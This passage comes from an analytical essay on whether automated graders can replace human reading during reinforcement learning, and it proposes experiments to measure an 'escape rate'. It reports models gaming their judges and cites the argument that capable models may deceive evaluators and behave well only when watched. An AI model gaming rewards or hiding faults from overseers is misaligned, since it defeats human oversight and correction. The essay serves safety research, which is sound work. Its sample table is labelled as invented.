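When people read outputs can matter as much as which outputs they read. In the example of summaries without verbs, someone who used all 1,000 readings on random outputs from the starting model would have about a 1% chance of finding a bad one. After training had raised the share of bad outputs to 18%, ten random readings would give an 86% chance. Spreading the same number of readings over training catches faults while the developer can still return to an earlier version of the policy.

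### How much human reading the remedies save

KL penalties, groups of reward models, reweighted labels, R2M and damaged examples made by a program can all be used without anyone reading new outputs. They are the best candidates for fully replacing human reading, and some of them greatly reduced overoptimization in simulated tests. But researchers often used reference scores to decide how to apply them. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues reported each method with the penalty that gave the best final score from the reference grader. A developer without a trustworthy reference grader would have to guess the setting or have people compare policies trained with different settings.

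Fresh labels, iterated RLHF and most adversarial training keep people reading outputs throughout, though the amount can be small. If people had supplied the labels in Wolf's experiment, they would have made 4,000 comparisons and read about 8,000 responses. This suggests that a grader can judge nearly all outputs as long as people keep reading a few from the current model, which is a weaker claim than that it can replace human reading entirely.

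Those few readings would be more useful if labellers could report problems as well as choose the better summary. When both summaries in a pair contain the same triple question mark and the same insult, choosing the less bad one doesn't record either flaw. A comment box or a button that stops the run would let the labeller report them.

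## What evidence would settle the question

Whether a grader can replace human readers depends on how often it gives high scores to outputs that people would reject on sight and whether training makes such outputs more common, both of which researchers could measure.

### The escape rate

The escape rate is the share of highly scored outputs that a human reader would call plainly wrong. To measure it, researchers set a minimum score before training, such as one that only a tenth of the starting model's outputs reach. At each stage of training, they draw a random sample of the outputs that reach this score and give it to readers who don't know the scores or the stage. The readers mark each output as plainly wrong or not, instead of choosing the better of two.

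The sample has to come from the current policy. A frozen grader gives a fixed test set the same scores after 1,000 training steps as it did before training, so an escape rate measured on that set can't change even if the policy's outputs do.

Researchers also need several measurements, because a policy can change abruptly during training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers counted as correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to format its answers with headings and bullet points in a way that led the judge to mark them correct. A check at step 300 would probably have found nothing unusual. The other models and reward mixes in the project looked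 normal, so checking only one training run could also miss such a jump.

The escape rate can stay flat while the number of failures grows. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together. If the bar had let through all of these attempts and no others, the escape rate would have risen only from 45% to 48%, even though the robot opened the wrong drawer almost twice as often. Researchers should therefore also report what share of all the policy's outputs are plainly wrong.

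Defenders of amortized oversight predict that the escape rate will stay flat or fall, since a grader that judges as people do would keep rejecting bad outputs as the policy improves. Critics predict that it will rise with further optimization, though it may fall at first while the policy makes ordinary improvements. A flat curve therefore supports the defenders only up to the amount of training tested, so researchers would need to train the policy about as hard as developers do.

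### Three versions of the same training

A rising escape rate would show that a frozen grader had failed, but not what people would have to do to prevent it. To find out, researchers could train the same starting model in three ways, with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps:

- With a frozen grader, nobody reads outputs during training.
- With routine labels, people compare pairs of current outputs at set intervals, and the researchers retrain the grader on their choices.
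- With free reading, people provide the same routine labels, and a few of them also read whatever outputs they like. These readers can add a criterion to the grader, search all outputs for a suspicious phrase, or stop the run.

Each version should run several times, because Ye and Benton found that the point where overoptimization begins can vary a lot between runs.

A separate panel then judges saved outputs from every stage. Its members should not have labelled or read anything during training, or they might apply standards they had put into the grader. To compare the final policies, they judge randomly chosen outputs, because the three graders differ by then and their high scores are no longer comparable. They also read batches of 50 outputs from one policy and describe anything odd.

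| Where the rate of plainly wrong outputs rises | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| In none of the versions | People can do their part before training, at least for this task and amount of training |
| Only with the frozen grader | People need to keep scoring current outputs, but reading freely adds little |
| With the frozen grader and with routine labels | Noticing unforeseen faults is a separate job, which routine labels can't do |
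| In all three versions | Readers miss the faults, or can't turn what they notice into a better grader |

The free-reading version uses more human time, which alone might explain any advantage. To check this, the researchers could repeat the routine-label version and spend the same extra hours on more labels.

The escape rates below are invented. Each version runs five times, and the panel reads 200 highly scored outputs from each run at each stage, so each figure comes from 1,000 outputs.

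| Version | Before training | After one third | After two thirds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | 2% | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| Routine labels | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Routine labels and free reading | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

With the frozen grader, the escape rate rises by 22 points. Routine labels prevent 16 points of that rise, so on these numbers scoring current outputs matters most, but free reading prevents 5 of the remaining 6 points.

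If all the outputs were independent, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 2 points, but outputs from the same run tend to share faults. The 8% could be the average of four runs at 2% and one at 32%, in which case the free-reading version might have been lucky. The results for each run therefore matter as much as the averages.

The panel would read 10,000 outputs for this table. With three readers per output and three minutes per reading, that comes to 1,500 hours, or about a month's work for nine people, which a large developer could afford.

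### What could distort the result

Many researchers use a stronger model in place of human readers. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to get frequent human feedback throughout training. To check their reference judge, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But both graders followed the judge's rubrics and scoring guidelines, so the check was unlikely to reveal faults that the rubrics don't cover.

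*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a better-blinded check. Three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, compared with 0.81). However, this judge only evaluated the policies, and a different judge supplied the rewards.

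A reference judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score on difficult medical questions peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* treats this as a sign of reward hacking, but acknowledges that it could also happen if the stronger judge's errors changed with the policy. Ruling out that explanation requires people to read the outputs.

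Researchers also need to know how often human reviewers make mistakes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how to measure this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes, mixed with human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection was often weak evidence of a serious fault.

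An escape-rate study could similarly mix in outputs already known to be good or plainly wrong. If readers flag a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the good ones, then

true escape rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

If a check catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, a measured fault rate of 10% means a true rate of about 6%. Training may make faults harder to see, so researchers should re-estimate the share of faults caught at each stage.

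Reading outputs one at a time can miss faults like the goblin metaphors. Ye and Benton trained some policies directly on the scores of their expert, a stronger AI model. With long enough training, even these policies' outputs lost variety, and the researchers had to decide by hand where to stop the runs. The panel should notice such a loss of variety because it reads outputs in batches of 50.

When people can't see some faults, a falling escape rate could mean that the policy is making fewer mistakes or that readers are catching fewer. Slow expert checks of a small sample would help distinguish the two. The experimental set-up can also make outputs harder to judge. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues limited outputs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write denser code that people struggled to read.

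Most of the experiments use small policies, and it is unclear how the results change with size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. With their crudest reward, the policy exploited the reward in 42.6% of outputs at 2 billion parameters and 18.3% at 32 billion, according to a reference judge. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of a weak judge grew by about 25 points during training whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Neither result suggests that larger policies exploit graders more, but 32 billion parameters is still small for a commercial model.

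Some faults are too rare to measure with a sample of any practical size. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 outputs with no example of the fault. If such a fault would be disastrous, people's time would be better spent searching for it directly.

### How close the published data come

One of the closest measures to an escape rate comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who measured the share of newly credited rubric items that the reference panel rejected. That share rose with the weak judge but not with the strong one, which suggests that each side could be right about some graders.

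They also sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited rubric items by type of error. The judges had credited items the answer only partly met, inferred claims it never made, or accepted something loosely related. The proportions of these errors barely changed during training. If this holds more widely, people could learn before training what kinds of mistakes to expect, though not how common they will become. But the panel applied the same rubrics as the training judge, so this analysis could not reveal faults the rubrics didn't cover. An answer with a wrongly credited item is also not necessarily plainly wrong as a whole.

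Yao and colleagues isolated the outputs that earned more reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. In several settings, these outputs exploited the reward more often than outputs overall did, so the reward gains were concentrated on failures. But their crudest reward measured little beyond the form of the answer and favoured refusals, so it reflected hardly any human judgment. When the reward also compared answers with a reference answer, average quality improved at every model size, although 26.4% of the largest model's outputs still got worse.

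METR's study used expert readers, which these experiments lack. Even after correcting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the projects' automatic tests. That is high for an escape rate, but many of the rejections were about style and code quality. The grader was also a set of software tests rather than a reward model or AI judge, and METR compared finished models rather than stages of training. The gap between the tests and the maintainers seemed to widen by about 10 percentage points a year as newer models came out, but this trend was weak and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

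Other studies with human raters don't measure an escape rate. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to write educational web pages, human ratings and the reward gave similar rankings of 128 pages, with a correlation of 0.75. But the reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings averaged 0.25. A grader can rank outputs much as people do and still score them far too high, so measuring the correlation can't replace measuring the escape rate.

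Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, used 1,200 human-annotated examples to test a detector that checks whether a score depends on things like formatting. The detector caught 79% of gaming cases, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. Acting on its warnings raised the rate at which people preferred the model's outputs by 8.3 points. These results are encouraging for automatic checks, but they don't show how gaming spreads during training.

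The study by Ye and Benton comes closest to comparing a frozen grader with a refreshed one. They compared each method with training a policy directly on the expert's scores. The policy trained with a frozen grader achieved 8% of the improvement from direct training for short stories and 39% for research plans. When they repeatedly retrained the grader on the expert's assessments of current outputs, the policy achieved the full improvement on both tasks, with a third as many assessments for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

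These results favour fresh labels, but they don't isolate the effect of freshness, because the frozen grader had never learned from the expert's assessments. The experiment also lacked free readers and a human panel. In one run, the researchers refreshed the grader by adding new examples to its instructions, and the stories eventually became extremely long and switched between languages, which any reader would have noticed.

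Developers rarely publish this kind of comparison from real products. One exception is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward model scored the new version higher in 53.6% to 57.6%, so it got the direction right but overestimated the gains.

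A larger disagreement appeared after the launch. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7% of users' conversations but only 43.7% of internal ones. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, engagement per active user fell 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized against the reward model. They then kept the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

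This is useful evidence that the problem occurs in a product with millions of users. But one failed version can't show where the safe limit is, and engagement is a poor measure of quality, since users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update also came back more often. Besides choosing between responses, Meta's annotators reported wrongful refusals and repetitive templates, and the company changed its questions when new failures appeared. This resembles the free-reading version, but Meta had no otherwise identical version without the extra reading, so the effect of that reading is unknown.

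The 2020 summarisation study remains the best example of people judging outputs at several levels of optimization. But its labellers compared each summary with the one the poster wrote and did not record which summaries were plainly wrong.

### Would the result apply to more capable models?

Even a well-run experiment on current models might reveal little about later ones. In *Appendices*, a Cold Takes supplement to a 2022 essay on AI takeover, researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that training on human feedback will lead a sufficiently capable model to "play the training game". Such a model does whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving its evaluators when it expects to get away with it. Cotra thought the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness of their own situation to do this, so experiments on them would barely change her view.

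She compared the problem to that of aliens who expect a human spaceship in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether to worry. She called the analogy deliberately extreme and thought researchers could learn more from small models than the aliens could from mice.

She expects that if people punish every misdeed they catch, the model will learn to avoid only the misdeeds they might catch. With diligent free readers, the escape rate would then fall towards zero, just as it would if the policy had become honest, so a low rate would not show which had happened.

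Later experiments have been more informative about conspicuous defects than her argument suggests. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to exploit its scoring within about 100 steps in every observed run, and it did so 79% of the time when tested. Neither this model nor the one that got favorable judgments from GPT-4o by using headings and bullet points needed to reason about its judge. Experiments on small models can therefore show whether a grader misses obvious defects, even if the models don't detect that they are in training.

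Cotra also said she would be reassured if researchers could show that a model has some ability, reward it for using that ability, and correctly predict that it will do some other particular thing instead. She wanted many such successes across different domains. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues provide part of this evidence. Their policy could presumably have written the nearly empty answers that its judge would accept, but it learned to exploit them only if earlier training had made them familiar. Luo and colleagues also tested a rule for predicting which mistakes training would spread, and it held in all nine of their studies. But these were small policies that learned by trial and error, so the results don't show what a model would do if it could work out the loophole by reasoning.

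Her objection still has force for hidden faults. Researchers could partly answer it by repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, on tasks where they know the right answer but the free readers don't. If the readers found fewer faults but the models made just as many errors when checked against the known answers, the models would be getting better at escaping notice. The test could still miss a model that recognised it and behaved well until it ended.
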